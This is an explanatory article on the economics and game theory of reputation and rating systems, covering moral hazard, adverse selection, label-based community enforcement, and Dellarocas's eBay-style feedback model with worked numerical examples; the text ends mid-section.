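# Rating systems in repeated interactions: when ratings discipline effort and when they reflect true quality

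## Hidden effort, hidden ability and what a rating can change

A rating system collects reports on people's past behavior and condenses them into short summaries that others check before dealing with those people. On eBay, buyers mark a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and later buyers see the totals. Drivers, freelancers, landlords and borrowers have similar scores. Economists study these systems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A rating can make people work harder, because their conduct now affects their future customers and pay. It can also show strangers who is good at the job. Much of the theory is about when a single number can do both.

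### One sale between strangers

In *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, a survey of online feedback, Dellarocas (2003) gives a simple example. A seller auctions an item that comes in two versions. The poor version costs the seller nothing and is worth 1 to a buyer; the good version costs 1 and is worth 3. The seller promises the good version, the buyers bid, and the winner pays before the seller decides which version to send.

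Suppose the buyer and seller will never meet again and nobody else will hear about the sale. The buyer has already paid, so shipping the good version would cost the seller 1 and bring in nothing. The seller therefore ships the poor version, whatever the price was. Buyers who understand this bid only 1, and the seller earns 1. A seller who could make a binding promise to ship the good version would attract bids of 3 and earn 2, so the seller would prefer to be bound. Competing buyers bid away their gains in either case, so the seller bears the whole loss from distrust.

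When effort is hidden, a person may take the reward and shirk, which economists call moral hazard. Effort means any costly action that raises the quality delivered and that others cannot observe directly, such as choosing the better item or packing it with care. Ability is a lasting trait, known at most to its holder, that affects the quality delivered at any given level of effort. Some sellers may have no good items to ship, or lack the skill to make them, and when ability is hidden, partners cannot tell good sellers from bad before dealing with them. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Delivered quality depends on both ability and effort, and a disappointed buyer usually cannot tell which was lacking. The remedies differ, because a lazy seller may respond to a threat, while an incapable one can only lose customers to a better seller.

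Repeated trade between the same two people can sometimes solve the problem of effort, but it is rare in large markets. In one five-month set of eBay data that Dellarocas cites, 89% of buyer–seller pairs traded only once. Any punishment therefore has to come from people the seller did not cheat. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes enforcement on such platforms as multilateral for this reason. A public rating lets later partners act on a stranger's bad experience.

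### The basic incentive condition

From here on, a rating is a summary of past performance that others use to decide how to treat the person rated. The update rule combines the old rating with the newest report to produce the new rating. For example, it might average all the stars a seller has ever received, or only those from the last ten sales. The matching rule determines who deals with whom. It is exogenous if it does not depend on ratings, as when a dispatcher sends the nearest driver, and endogenous if it does, as when a platform lists highly rated sellers first.

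Reports are sometimes wrong, as when a courier crushes a well-packed parcel or an easygoing buyer praises a shoddy item. Game theorists call monitoring imperfect when good effort sometimes leads to a bad report and poor effort sometimes leads to a good one. Here α is the chance of a bad report when the seller makes an effort, and β is the chance of one when the seller does not, with β larger than α. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff one period from now is worth today. It is low for people who are impatient or who sell so rarely that the next sale is far off.

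Take a seller with a good rating, and suppose that a bad report turns it into a bad one. Let G be the value of everything the seller can expect to earn from the next period on with a good rating, let B be the same value with a bad rating, and let D = G − B. The buyer has paid a price p, and effort costs c. The seller then compares:

- with effort: p − c + δ[(1 − α)G + αB]
- without effort: p + δ[(1 − β)G + βB]

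Subtracting one line from the other shows that effort pays only if

**c ≤ δ(β − α)D.**

The price p drops out because the seller keeps today's payment whether or not they exert effort. A higher price today therefore doesn't increase effort, and the seller's only incentive is the difference in how they are treated later.

Let c = 1, δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, so that half of all cheated buyers complain and one satisfied buyer in ten complains by mistake. Then 0.9 × 0.4 × D must be at least 1, so D must be at least about 2.8, which means a good rating has to be worth nearly three times the cost of effort. If reports were always accurate (α = 0, β = 1), a D of about 1.1 would be enough. If α were 0.1 but only one cheated buyer in five complained, D would have to be at least about 11. If α and β were equal, no reward could be large enough, because effort would not affect the rating.

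D comes from how other people respond to the rating. Buyers may pay a higher price, more of them may buy, or an endogenous matching rule may give the seller better partners. In communities without prices, people may treat those in good standing more kindly, as later models of labels and punishment assume. Buyers' beliefs can also create D. If buyers think that a few sellers are always honest, an ordinary seller has a reason to imitate them. In game theory, a "commitment type" is a hypothetical person who always behaves in one fixed way, as these honest sellers do.

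The update rule matters as much as the response, because it sets how long a bad rating lasts. In the auction above, a seller earns 2 per sale when buyers trust them and 1 when buyers don't. If a bad report brings distrust for one sale, after which the good rating returns, D is only about 0.9 with the same δ, α and β, so the seller cheats. Four sales of distrust raise D to about 2.6, which is still too little, and five raise it to about 3.0, which is enough to keep the seller honest. Permanent distrust would raise it to about 5.3. But an honest seller also gets a bad report once in ten sales, so each extra sale of distrust lowers honest sellers' earnings too.

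### Why an honest seller needs something to lose

Well before online ratings existed, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out a version of this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They studied whether the fear of losing customers could keep firms honest without courts. They assumed that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and stops buying anything from it whose quality they cannot check in advance. Even so, the firm cheats if the market is perfectly competitive. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the good product, so the firm earns no profit from staying honest and loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, so the good product disappears from the market.

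A price above cost keeps the firm honest if the extra profit on future sales is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay, and they point out that Adam Smith had noticed something similar in the high wages of goldsmiths, whom customers trust with precious metals. In their account, new entrants don't eliminate the premium, because buyers refuse to believe a promise of quality at a lower price. Firms instead compete by sinking money into things like signs and brand names, which lose their value if customers leave.

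Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the premium has to be; *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) is the published version. Let c(q) be the cost of making quality q, q₀ the lowest quality that sellers may legally offer, and r the interest rate per period. The price of quality q is then

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

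If the good version costs 1 more than the poor one and δ is 0.9, r and the premium per sale are both about 0.11. The incentive condition gives the same answer. With faultless reports, D must be about 1.1, which is the value of a margin of 0.11 on every future sale. If reports have the earlier error rates and one bad report ends the business for good, the necessary margin rises to about 0.53, nearly five times as much, because half of all cheating goes unpunished and an honest seller cannot count on keeping the income for long.

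The premium in Shapiro's model also repays the cost of becoming known. A newcomer has to sell the good version at the price of the poor one at first. It loses 1 on that first sale, and the later premiums have a present value of exactly 1 at that moment, so the firm makes no excess profit over its whole life. Shapiro also considered slower updating, in which a share γ of the old reputation carries over each period. The premium then behaves as if the interest rate were r/(1 − γ), so carrying over half of the old reputation doubles the premium. The same formula holds if γ is the chance that buyers never discover the true quality.

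Both models depend on assumptions that real markets often break. Klein and Leffler assume that a disgraced firm cannot return to the same industry under a new name, a practice known as whitewashing. They also note that the arrangement fails if everyone knows which period will be the firm's last. The firm has nothing to lose in that period, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality, which means the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before either, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about when the firm will close is enough to prevent this. Their most important assumption for this section is that all firms have the same technology, so buyers use a firm's record to decide whether to punish it but learn nothing from it about which firms are more capable.

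### What it means for a rating to reflect quality

People who ask whether ratings are accurate may have different things in mind, and a rating can pass one test while failing another.

**The rating equals delivered quality.** A seller with 4.2 stars has, on average, delivered goods worth 4.2 stars. Rating inflation breaks this link because ratings rise without a matching rise in delivered quality. Careless raters can cause it, but Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, find that platforms that rely on sales commissions also have an incentive to inflate ratings.

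Ratings that match delivered quality perfectly can still rank sellers incorrectly by ability. Suppose delivered quality is ability plus effort. A seller with ability 3 who makes no effort delivers 3, while a seller with ability 2 who makes an effort of 2 delivers 4, so the less able seller gets the higher rating.

Errors in reports can also scramble a ranking, even when they are unbiased. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, describes a journal editor whose referee grades papers correctly 80% of the time and is otherwise two grades too high or too low, with equal probability. If the editor publishes only the top-rated 5% of papers, their average quality is close to B+, but publishing the top-rated 13% raises the average to A−. The next grade down is a better sign of quality than the top grade because many of the top-rated papers are middling ones that the referee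 overrated. A higher score is good news about ability, whatever people believed beforehand, only if the odds of getting the higher score rather than a lower one never fall as ability rises.

A rating is informative in this sense if it helps others decide, even if the number is not literally true. If every rating is exactly one star too high and buyers know it, they can subtract the star and lose no information. Even a perfectly truthful rating does not help buyers choose among sellers who all deliver the same thing.

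The standard way to compare informativeness comes from the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) built on a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source of evidence is more informative than another if, for any decision, it lets a decision maker achieve every result the other would allow. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out two equivalent conditions. The first is that adding noise to the more informative source can reproduce the less informative one. The second is that every decision maker, whatever their prior beliefs and stakes, likes the more informative source at least as well.

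In a simple example, sellers are equally likely to be good or poor, and a rating system labels each one "good" or "poor". One system labels 90% of each kind correctly and another labels 70% correctly. Flipping a random quarter of the first system's labels reproduces the second system, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Random flipping cannot turn the 70% labels into 90% ones. A buyer who gains 1 for each correct guess would be right half the time without a label, so the better system adds 0.4 per guess on average and the weaker one adds 0.2.

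Many pairs of systems cannot be ordered this way. For example, a lenient system might pass every good seller but also 40% of the poor ones, while a strict one fails every poor seller but also 40% of the good ones. Adding noise to either cannot produce the other, because only the strict system's "pass" proves that a seller is good and only the lenient system's "fail" proves that a seller is poor. Suppose half the sellers are good, and a buyer who buys only from those who pass gains 2 from a good seller and loses 1 to a poor one. The buyer then expects 0.8 per seller with the lenient system and 0.6 with the strict one. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, the figures become 0.1 and 0.3, so neither system can be called more accurate without knowing what the rating is for. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with only two kinds of seller, comparing systems requires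 looking only at these two kinds of error, passing poor sellers and failing good ones.

### Discipline and information

A rating can discipline people, meaning that it changes what they do. This effect depends on D and on how strongly reports respond to effort. A rating can also inform others, helping them predict what they will get and choose accordingly, but only if people with different ratings deliver different quality.

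Blackwell's comparison takes the thing to be learned as fixed, but a rating that changes effort also changes the quality that buyers are trying to predict. A rating can therefore discipline effort without revealing ability, or reveal ability without disciplining effort. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* studies sellers whose costs and abilities everyone knows, so a rating can only discipline. Suppose it succeeds, and every seller with a good rating ships the good version. With the error rates used above, one sale in ten still ends in a bad report. The sellers who receive one are as able as the rest and worked as hard, but buyers have to treat them worse, because otherwise D would be zero and no seller would make an effort. At the other extreme are surgeons who all do their best whatever their scores. Ratings can help patients choose among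 them but don't change how they operate. Most markets lie in between, where a long record can serve buyers well but weaken sellers' motive to work, because one more report barely changes the record.

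## Ratings as labels that tell strangers whom to reward or punish

When everyone in a market is known to have the same ability, a rating can only discipline effort. Strangers then only need to learn from it whether to reward or punish a person, so it can leave out what the person did, how often and to whom.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) models people who change partners over time. Each person carries a label "such as reputation, membership, or licence", which the community revises by a fixed rule. Kandori proves that if people are patient enough, labels can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, even among people who will never meet twice.

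*Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995) uses labels of the same kind. *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement* (Ahn and Suominen, 1999) notes that in both models, partners see each other's labels before they act, and their new labels depend only on their old labels and their actions. The updating is local because nobody has to know how the rest of the community is behaving, but someone, such as a credit bureau, still has to keep the labels current. According to Hasker, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proved their result for an infinitely large population and Kandori extended it to finite ones, but Kandori's strategy fails if even one person can choose a partner.

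### A label with two values

In a hypothetical community, each person receives one request for help per period from a random stranger and makes one request to another stranger. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so everyone gains 2 per period if everyone helps. The receiver will probably never meet the helper again and cannot return the favor. If nobody knows how anyone else has behaved in the past, everyone refuses to help.

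In a simple version, each person has a label, Good or Bad, and everyone starts as Good. Good people help Good people and refuse Bad ones. A Good person who does anything else becomes Bad forever, and Bad people help nobody. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a Good person who refuses another Good person saves 1 today but gives up 2 in every later period, a loss worth 18 today. Good people also want to punish Bad ones, because refusing a Bad person saves 1 and leaves their own label unchanged. Wolitzky proves a general version of this result for infinite populations and reports that it still holds with a little noise.

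The scheme depends on an update rule that excuses only some refusals. If every refusal made a person Bad, people who refused the Bad would lose their own standing, so nobody would punish anyone.

### Punishing everyone for one person's offense

Kandori also showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation without labels. In his example, people play the prisoner's dilemma. Two people who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. A person who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses ℓ. Everyone is anonymous and sees only what happens in their own matches. Each person cooperates until someone defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone.

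One defection therefore spreads through the community. The number of defectors roughly doubles each period at first, so in a community of 1,000 nearly everyone would be defecting after about 12 periods. This gives a patient person good reason not to defect first.

Victims of a defection have less reason to start defecting themselves. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, someone who meets a defector in the first period knows that almost everybody else is still cooperating. That person may do better to absorb the loss and keep cooperating, which slows the spread of defection. Kandori's strategy works only if ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is so large that nobody wants to risk it, and the ℓ required becomes implausibly large as the community grows. Under this strategy, a single mistake also ends cooperation permanently.

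Glenn Ellison fixed much of this in 1994 by adding a random amnesty, after which everyone goes back to cooperating. He set the chance of amnesty so that a person who has seen no defection is just willing to cooperate. Anyone who has seen one then prefers to defect, because one more defection does less damage when others are already spreading it. With the amnesty, cooperation can recover from occasional independent slips. It may not recover if some people always defect, because someone who has met many defectors may decide that the community is full of them and ignore the next amnesty. Ahn and Suominen likewise point out that a single "insane" player can ruin cooperation for everyone.

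Contagion also works poorly in ordinary markets, because a buyer who gets a poor item from one seller has no reason to refuse the next, who is probably still honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) devised a scheme that avoids this problem, which Pei describes in phases. Buyers ignore early cheating for a long time and start punishing only when they can believe that cheating has already spread widely. This shows that cooperation is possible in principle, but the scheme is hard to follow for people who know only their own purchases.

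Wolitzky considers a large anonymous community in which each person has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. If an ordinary person starts behaving this way, the community looks almost as it would if chance had produced one more habitual defector. The others therefore barely react, and the person gains by defecting. He reports a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, that average payoffs in a large enough community fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient people are.

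Letting people recognize each other helps only if the same pairs meet often. Otherwise each person learns about one partner per period, while the information needed to keep track of N people grows in proportion to N. By the time anyone has gathered it, the punishment is too far away to matter. Gossip can solve this if partners share their opinions of every other member, because the information they exchange then grows with the community. Wolitzky concludes that large groups need personal sanctions backed by a lot of information. This is a strong argument against contagion, but it supports labels, since a platform that keeps a label for every member supplies information on the scale he says is necessary.

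### How long a punishment can last

If Bad labels are permanent and one report in a hundred is wrong, about 63% of the people who always followed the Good–Bad rule would be labeled Bad after 100 periods. A community with reporting errors therefore needs a way for people to regain a Good label.

Suppose that a refusal brings T periods without help, after which the person returns to good standing. People under punishment must keep helping anyone in good standing, and each further refusal starts the count again. A person in good standing who refuses a request saves 1 and loses the next T periods of help. They comply if

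**1 ≤ 3(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).**

With δ = 0.9, one period of punishment is enough, since the right-hand side is already 2.7.

It is harder to get people to accept the punishment once it starts. Someone in the first period of it has already lost the help they would have received over the next few periods. If they do as they should, help returns T periods from now. If they refuse, it returns one period later, so a refusal costs them only one distant period of help. They comply only if

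**1 ≤ 3δᵀ.**

The right-hand side is 1.05 for T = 10 and 0.94 for T = 11, so punishments longer than ten periods fail because the person does better by never helping anyone again. The incentive to help is stronger later in the punishment, when a new refusal would postpone help the person would soon receive. Greater patience raises the limit, to 109 periods if δ is 0.99.

An eleven-period punishment would still deter people in good standing, since it amounts to expulsion. But it does harm after mistakes, because expelled people stop helping. Those in good standing then find help less often and have less reason to protect their standing. When punished people keep helping, good standing is worth the same no matter how many others are being punished.

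### Rating protocols and mistaken reports

*Social Norms for Online Communities* (Zhang, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) treats this kind of scheme as an engineering problem. Each protocol has ratings from 0 to L, a recommendation about whether to help for each pair of ratings, and a rule for updating ratings. A member's rating rises by one step, up to L, after a report that they followed the recommendation, and drops to 0 after a report that they didn't. New members start at L.

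Each report is wrong with probability ε. If helping costs c, a person follows a recommendation to help when

**c ≤ δ(1 − 2ε)[V(next step up) − V(0)],**

where V is the value of everything a person with that rating can expect. This is the basic incentive condition from the previous section, with the two kinds of error equally likely. Here δ also includes the chance that the person is still a member next period.

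If everyone in the helping example with two ratings helps only those with the higher one, the value in brackets is 3, or one period's help. The scheme then works as long as no more than about 31% of reports are wrong.

Well before errors are that common, they cause people who did nothing wrong to be punished. If 10% of reports are wrong and nobody leaves, 90% of members are in good standing with one-period punishments and 66% with four-period punishments. Ten-period punishments would leave only 35% in good standing, but people would no longer serve them. At this error rate, the effort is less worthwhile because someone at the bottom needs an unbroken run of good reports to regain good standing. The longest punishment they will accept therefore falls from ten periods to four.

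In such a community, punishment works better when it is short and when it is selective. Zhang and colleagues worked out the best recommendations for a system with two ratings. In the example with 10% errors, highly rated people should refuse to help those with low ratings, but low-rated people should help each other. This meets 91% of requests instead of 90%. If the helper lost less than about 7% of what the recipient gained, the community could limit refusals to cases where both people had low ratings, and would then meet 99% of requests. If the helper lost more than 72% of what the recipient gained, two ratings could not sustain any help.

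Their fixed protocols always fall short of the social optimum when reports contain errors. *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (2013) shows how to reach the optimum with still only two ratings, by letting the recommendations change over time and using different punishments in different situations. Three recommended plans are enough, even when errors are large.

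### How little a record can hold

All these update rules use the partner's label, but many real records contain only what the person did. Wolitzky calls these first-order records. Someone reading one cannot tell whether a refusal to cooperate punished a cheat or exploited an honest partner.

In the helping example, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and changes a first-order record in the same way, whoever asks. If protecting the record is worth more than 1, people help everyone, including cheats, and if it is worth less, they help nobody. They will distinguish between deserving and undeserving partners only if it is worth exactly 1.

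Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that a community can build cooperation when people see their partner's complete list of past actions and are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Because they are indifferent, they are willing to base their choice on that list. Heller and Mohlin (2018) found in *Observations on Cooperation* that such arrangements collapse if even a small share of people behave in a fixed way regardless of their interests.

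When each person sees only a few randomly chosen past actions of their partner, whether cooperation can survive depends on g, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ, the loss a person avoids by defecting against a defector. If g is smaller than ℓ, a future penalty between the two can stop people from exploiting cooperators without stopping them from punishing defectors. If people see at least two actions, they can sustain cooperation by cooperating when they see no defections, defecting some of the time when they see exactly one, and defecting when they see two or more.

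If g is larger than ℓ, always defecting is the only stable outcome in the main model. People then gain most by defecting against someone likely to cooperate, so a record full of defections brings better treatment. The helping example lies on the boundary, because g and ℓ are both 0.5 when measured in units of the net gain from mutual help.

The result changes if people can also see whether their partner's past matches ended in conflict. Cooperation is then possible whenever g is below (1 + ℓ)/2, which is 0.75 in the helping example. The best record that Heller and Mohlin found shows only what a person did to partners who cooperated. It supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, because people can punish a defector by defecting without harming their own record.

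The record can also be a running count. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) models a population in which each person's record counts their defections, with a small chance that a cooperative act is recorded as a defection. A person is in good standing while the count is below some number K, and two people cooperate only if both are in good standing. If K is too low, errors eventually put nearly every long-lived person in bad standing. If K is too high, a person with a clean record can defect many times before losing good standing.

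When lives are long and errors rare, these strategies sustain cooperation only if g is less than ℓ/(1 + ℓ), and even then the share of cooperators cannot exceed ℓ/(1 + ℓ). With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, that limit is 71%. The helping example fails the condition because its g of 0.5 is more than 0.33. This condition applies when people can punish only by defecting. Wolitzky reports that first-order records support cooperation much more widely if people can simply walk away from a bad partner. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner they expect to cooperate, so the record doesn't need to separate fair punishments from unfair ones. Online buyers can usually walk away, since skipping a badly rated seller is not itself an offense.

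A record can deter default better when it shows less detail. Wolitzky describes a model by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas in which lenders see when a borrower last defaulted, but only for the past T periods. A borrower whose default is about to drop off the record has a strong reason to repay, so lenders will lend to them. This effectively shortens the record to T − 1 periods, and the same reasoning applies to each shorter record until no punishment is left. If lenders see only whether a default occurred in the last T periods, they cannot tell which borrowers' defaults are about to drop off, so the punishment remains in force.

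*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies the simplest possible record, a single bit. People act twice, once when young with an older partner and once when old with a younger one. A young person who defects against a cooperator acquires a stigma, which only the next partner sees. Some people are honest and cooperate with anyone whose record is clear. The rest are strategic and differ in how much they lose when someone exploits them. Strategic people may cooperate when young but always defect when old, because they have no later partner.

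Suppose that exploiting a cooperator yields three times the payoff of mutual cooperation, and that 60% of people are honest. What strategic young people expect of each other can then be self-fulfilling. If they expect their peers to cooperate with partners who have clear records, a clear record is valuable enough that they all cooperate. If they expect defection, a clear record is worth too little and none of them cooperate. They cooperate when they expect more than about 24% of their strategic peers to do so, and this threshold falls to about 6% if 65% of people are honest.

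The bit is also evidence of whether someone is honest, because only strategic people ever acquire the stigma. This evidence is strongest when the stigma disciplines nobody. If no strategic person cooperates, 79% of older people with clear records are honest, compared with 60% of the population. If all strategic people cooperate in their youth, every record is clear, so the share is only 60%, the same as in the population.

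### Conduct without ability

Honesty in that model is a fixed way of behaving, unrelated to skill. The theory of labels generally assumes that people are equally able to do what the community asks, so a bad label can only mean that someone misbehaved or that a report was wrong, not that they tried and lacked the ability.

Zhang and van der Schaar (2011), in *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications*, explicitly assume that all workers are equally capable. They designed a protocol for websites where people do small tasks for pay. A bad report moves a worker down one step on a rating ladder as a warning, but at the lowest working level it shuts the worker out for several periods. They argue that the assumption of equal ability matters little, because the protocol would keep incapable people out most of the time anyway.

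Ratings can shut out workers who cannot do the tasks. If the penalty lasts nine periods and reports are accurate, such a worker eventually works only one period in ten. But a capable worker who never tries has exactly the same record. High ratings are ambiguous too. Reports show only whether a worker solved the task, so a barely competent worker and a brilliant one who both make an effort end up with the same rating, and a requester with an unusually hard task cannot tell which of them to hire.

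## Ratings as penalties for sellers whose ability is known

If buyers already know how able a seller is, a rating only has to keep the seller making an effort. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, give the example of a barber who can shave every customer well but would save time by doing a sloppy job. They call discouraging such shirking the sanctioning role of ratings, as opposed to the signaling role of showing which sellers are better. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, works out how well a rating like eBay's can discourage low effort.

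In his model, one seller offers one item per period, indefinitely, and always promises good quality. Several buyers, each present for only one period, bid for the item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. After being paid, the seller decides whether to make an effort, which costs c. The item turns out bad with probability α if the seller makes the effort and with the higher probability β if not. A bad item is worth nothing, and a good one is worth w to the second-highest bidder. Everyone knows all these numbers. Buyers bid what they expect the item to be worth, so the price is w times the chance of a good item.

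The winner then reports honestly whether the item was good or bad. The platform stores N reports and shows buyers only x, the number of negatives among them. Each new report replaces a stored one chosen at random, so x is roughly the number of negatives in the last N sales. Because the choice is random, the seller cannot predict which report will drop out next and exploit it. eBay's member profile at the time similarly showed totals for the past six months.

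### The best equilibrium

The model has many equilibria. In one of them the seller never works, buyers expect this, and the rating makes no difference. If w is large enough compared with c, there are better ones. In the best one for the seller, the probability of effort is

**s(x) = 1 − x(1 − δ + δ/N)c / [δ(β − α)²w].**

The seller always works when the record is clean, and each negative lowers the chance of effort by the same amount. The price falls in step. With Dellarocas's illustrative numbers (δ = 0.999, α = 0.1, β = 1, w = 1.5c and N = 30), the formula gives:

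| Negatives among 30 reports | Chance of effort | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.35c |
| 1 | 97% | 1.31c |
| 10 | 72% | 0.97c |
| 20 | 43% | 0.59c |
| 30 | 15% | 0.21c |

In this equilibrium, a seller with a damaged record works less, even though working is the way to repair it. The seller's only reason to work is the effect of the next report on later prices. One more negative report costs the seller the same amount whatever the record, and that amount exactly offsets the cost of effort. The seller is therefore indifferent between working and shirking at every x, and is willing to do whatever buyers expect.

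Buyers bid less because they expect less effort, not to punish the seller. They will never meet the seller again, so they have no interest in the seller's future conduct.

### The cost of punishing bad luck

A seller with a clean record always makes an effort, so if they receive a negative rating, the cause is always bad luck. Buyers know this but still lower their bids, because a negative rating without consequences would not deter sellers from shirking. Dellarocas compares this to Green and Porter's 1984 theory of cartels, in which firms temporarily abandon their agreement after an unexplained fall in the market price, even though weak demand may have caused it.

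The size of the resulting loss follows from the basic incentive condition, c ≤ δ(β − α)D, where D is now the value the seller loses through one more negative. The smallest penalty that motivates effort is D = c/[δ(β − α)]. A seller who works still receives a negative with probability α and loses D from the next period on, so the expected cost per period, valued today, is

**αδD = αc/(β − α).**

With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the loss is about 0.11c. A seller who could make a binding promise to work would sell at 0.9 × 1.5c = 1.35c, spend c on effort and earn 0.35c per period. With ratings, a seller who starts with a clean record earns about 0.24c, nearly a third less. Greater patience doesn't reduce the loss, because δ cancels out of the formula for it.

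When a buyer bids less, the buyer keeps the money the seller loses, so the loss to the market comes from sales in which the seller doesn't work. With the numbers in the table, the seller works in only about 64% of sales in the long run, and the seller's record contains nearly 13 negatives out of 30 on average, compared with three for a seller who always worked. Each decline starts with bad luck, but most of the negatives that follow come from shirking, which buyers by then expect.

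The loss also rules out some worthwhile effort. Effort raises the chance of a good item by 0.9 here, so it is worth its cost whenever w is above about 1.11c. But if w is below about 1.23c, the loss would use up everything that effort adds, and the seller never works. When w is between these two values, buyers would pay for effort, but no published history of reports can induce it.

Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, derive the same loss in a simple game between one long-lived player with two possible actions and a series of short-lived players. If both sides were long-lived, a penalty for one could be a reward for the other, and punishment would waste little or nothing. A buyer who is about to leave the market cannot collect a future reward, so the only available incentive is to lower the seller's own future payoff.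 If good conduct triggers punishment with probability p and bad conduct with probability q, and cheating gains the seller g, the loss is pg/(q − p), which depends on the ratio of q to p. In the example, a seller who cheats is ten times as likely to get a negative rating as one who works, and the loss is a ninth of the cost of effort. If the ratio were five, as with the error rates in the first section, the loss would be a quarter of that cost.

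Complaints are more useful than rave reviews for disciplining sellers. Suppose that 2% of buyers rave about a seller who works and 1% about one who doesn't. A platform that punished sellers whenever a buyer didn't rave would punish the seller who works 98% of the time and the one who doesn't 99% of the time. If the penalty were just large enough to make effort worthwhile, a seller who works would still lose an average of 98 times the cost of effort. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found in 1991 that occasional bad news supports cooperation better than occasional good news, and Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to their example with short-lived partners.

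The loss is unavoidable only if the platform publishes reports as they come in. Dellarocas (2006) found in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?* that publishing a summary once every k sales can induce more effort if ratings are noisy and margins high enough. Suppose the platform publishes reports in pairs, buyers react only to a double negative, and the seller chooses effort for both sales before seeing either report. A seller who works both times gets two negatives 1% of the time, and one who shirks once gets them 10% of the time. Leaving discounting aside, the penalty must be about 11c to deter shirking, ten times as large as before. But honest sellers incur it only 1% of the time, so their expected loss is still 0.11c, now spread over two sales instead of one.

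Longer batches of ratings need even larger penalties. *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, explains that they also give a fraudulent seller more time to cheat people before anyone finds out. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Witkowski, 2012) points out that updating ratings less often cannot entirely prevent occasional cheating.

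### Why a longer record does not help

In this model, if the margin is large enough, showing more history does not reduce the loss. The seller's best payoff is the same for every number of reports N that the platform shows, even though 30 reports separate bad luck from shirking better than one does.

The reason is that D, the total cost of a negative, has to be the same whatever the size of the window. In this model, a new report replaces one of the N on record at random, so a negative stays on the record for N periods on average. If the platform shows only the latest report, a negative lowers the price by about 1.11c for a single sale. In a window of 30, it lowers the price by only about 0.04c, but for about 30 sales. Both penalties give the seller the same incentive to work, and a seller who works is equally likely to incur either.

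Publishing the seller's complete history cannot do better than the simple rating. If V is the seller's value in the best equilibrium that any published history could support, the seller's future is worth at most V after a good report. After a bad report it must be worth at least D less than after a good one, or the seller would shirk. A seller who works therefore loses at least αδD per period on average, the same loss that the simple rating imposes. Dellarocas proves this bound with a method that Fudenberg and Levine (1989) developed for games of this kind in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*.

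The condition on the margin is

**w/c > [δ + N(1 − δ)] / [δ(β − α)²],**

and here N does matter. The price cannot fall below what buyers would pay a seller who never works, so there is a limit to how much punishment each sale can carry. A long window spreads the punishment over later sales, which count for less today, and so needs a larger total. For a seller with frequent sales the difference is negligible: at δ = 0.999 the required w is about 1.24c for the latest report alone and 1.27c for a window of 30. At δ = 0.9, the value used in earlier examples, the figures are about 1.37c and 5.35c. Short records are therefore better for occasional sellers. They also do better if sellers can change identities and newcomers have to start with the worst rating.

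The result also depends on the model's other assumptions. The model has only two levels of effort and two outcomes, and Dellarocas left open what happens with more. Buyers know the seller's costs and the odds of a good item, so they learn nothing more from a long record than from a short one. When ability is hidden, buyers also use the record to judge the seller's ability, so its length matters.

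*Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, the 2005 journal version, shows that the results hold approximately even when many sellers with different ratings compete to sell the same item, as long as there are many buyers. Prices adjust until a cheap item from a badly rated seller is as good a deal as an expensive one from a well-rated seller, so both still attract bids.

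### Mistaken and missing reports

If a share ε of buyers report the opposite of what they received, sellers who work get more negatives and sellers who shirk get fewer. With ε = 5% in the running example, a seller who works gets a negative 14% of the time instead of 10%, and one who shirks gets one 95% of the time instead of always. The loss rises from 0.11c to 0.17c, which leaves the seller with about half of what a binding promise would earn. If more than about 15% of reports are wrong, the seller never works. As with accurate reports, publishing a longer history would not help.

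A missing report differs from a mistaken one because the platform can decide how to count it. Suppose half of buyers leave no report, whether or not they are satisfied, and w is 3c, so a binding promise would earn 1.7c per sale.

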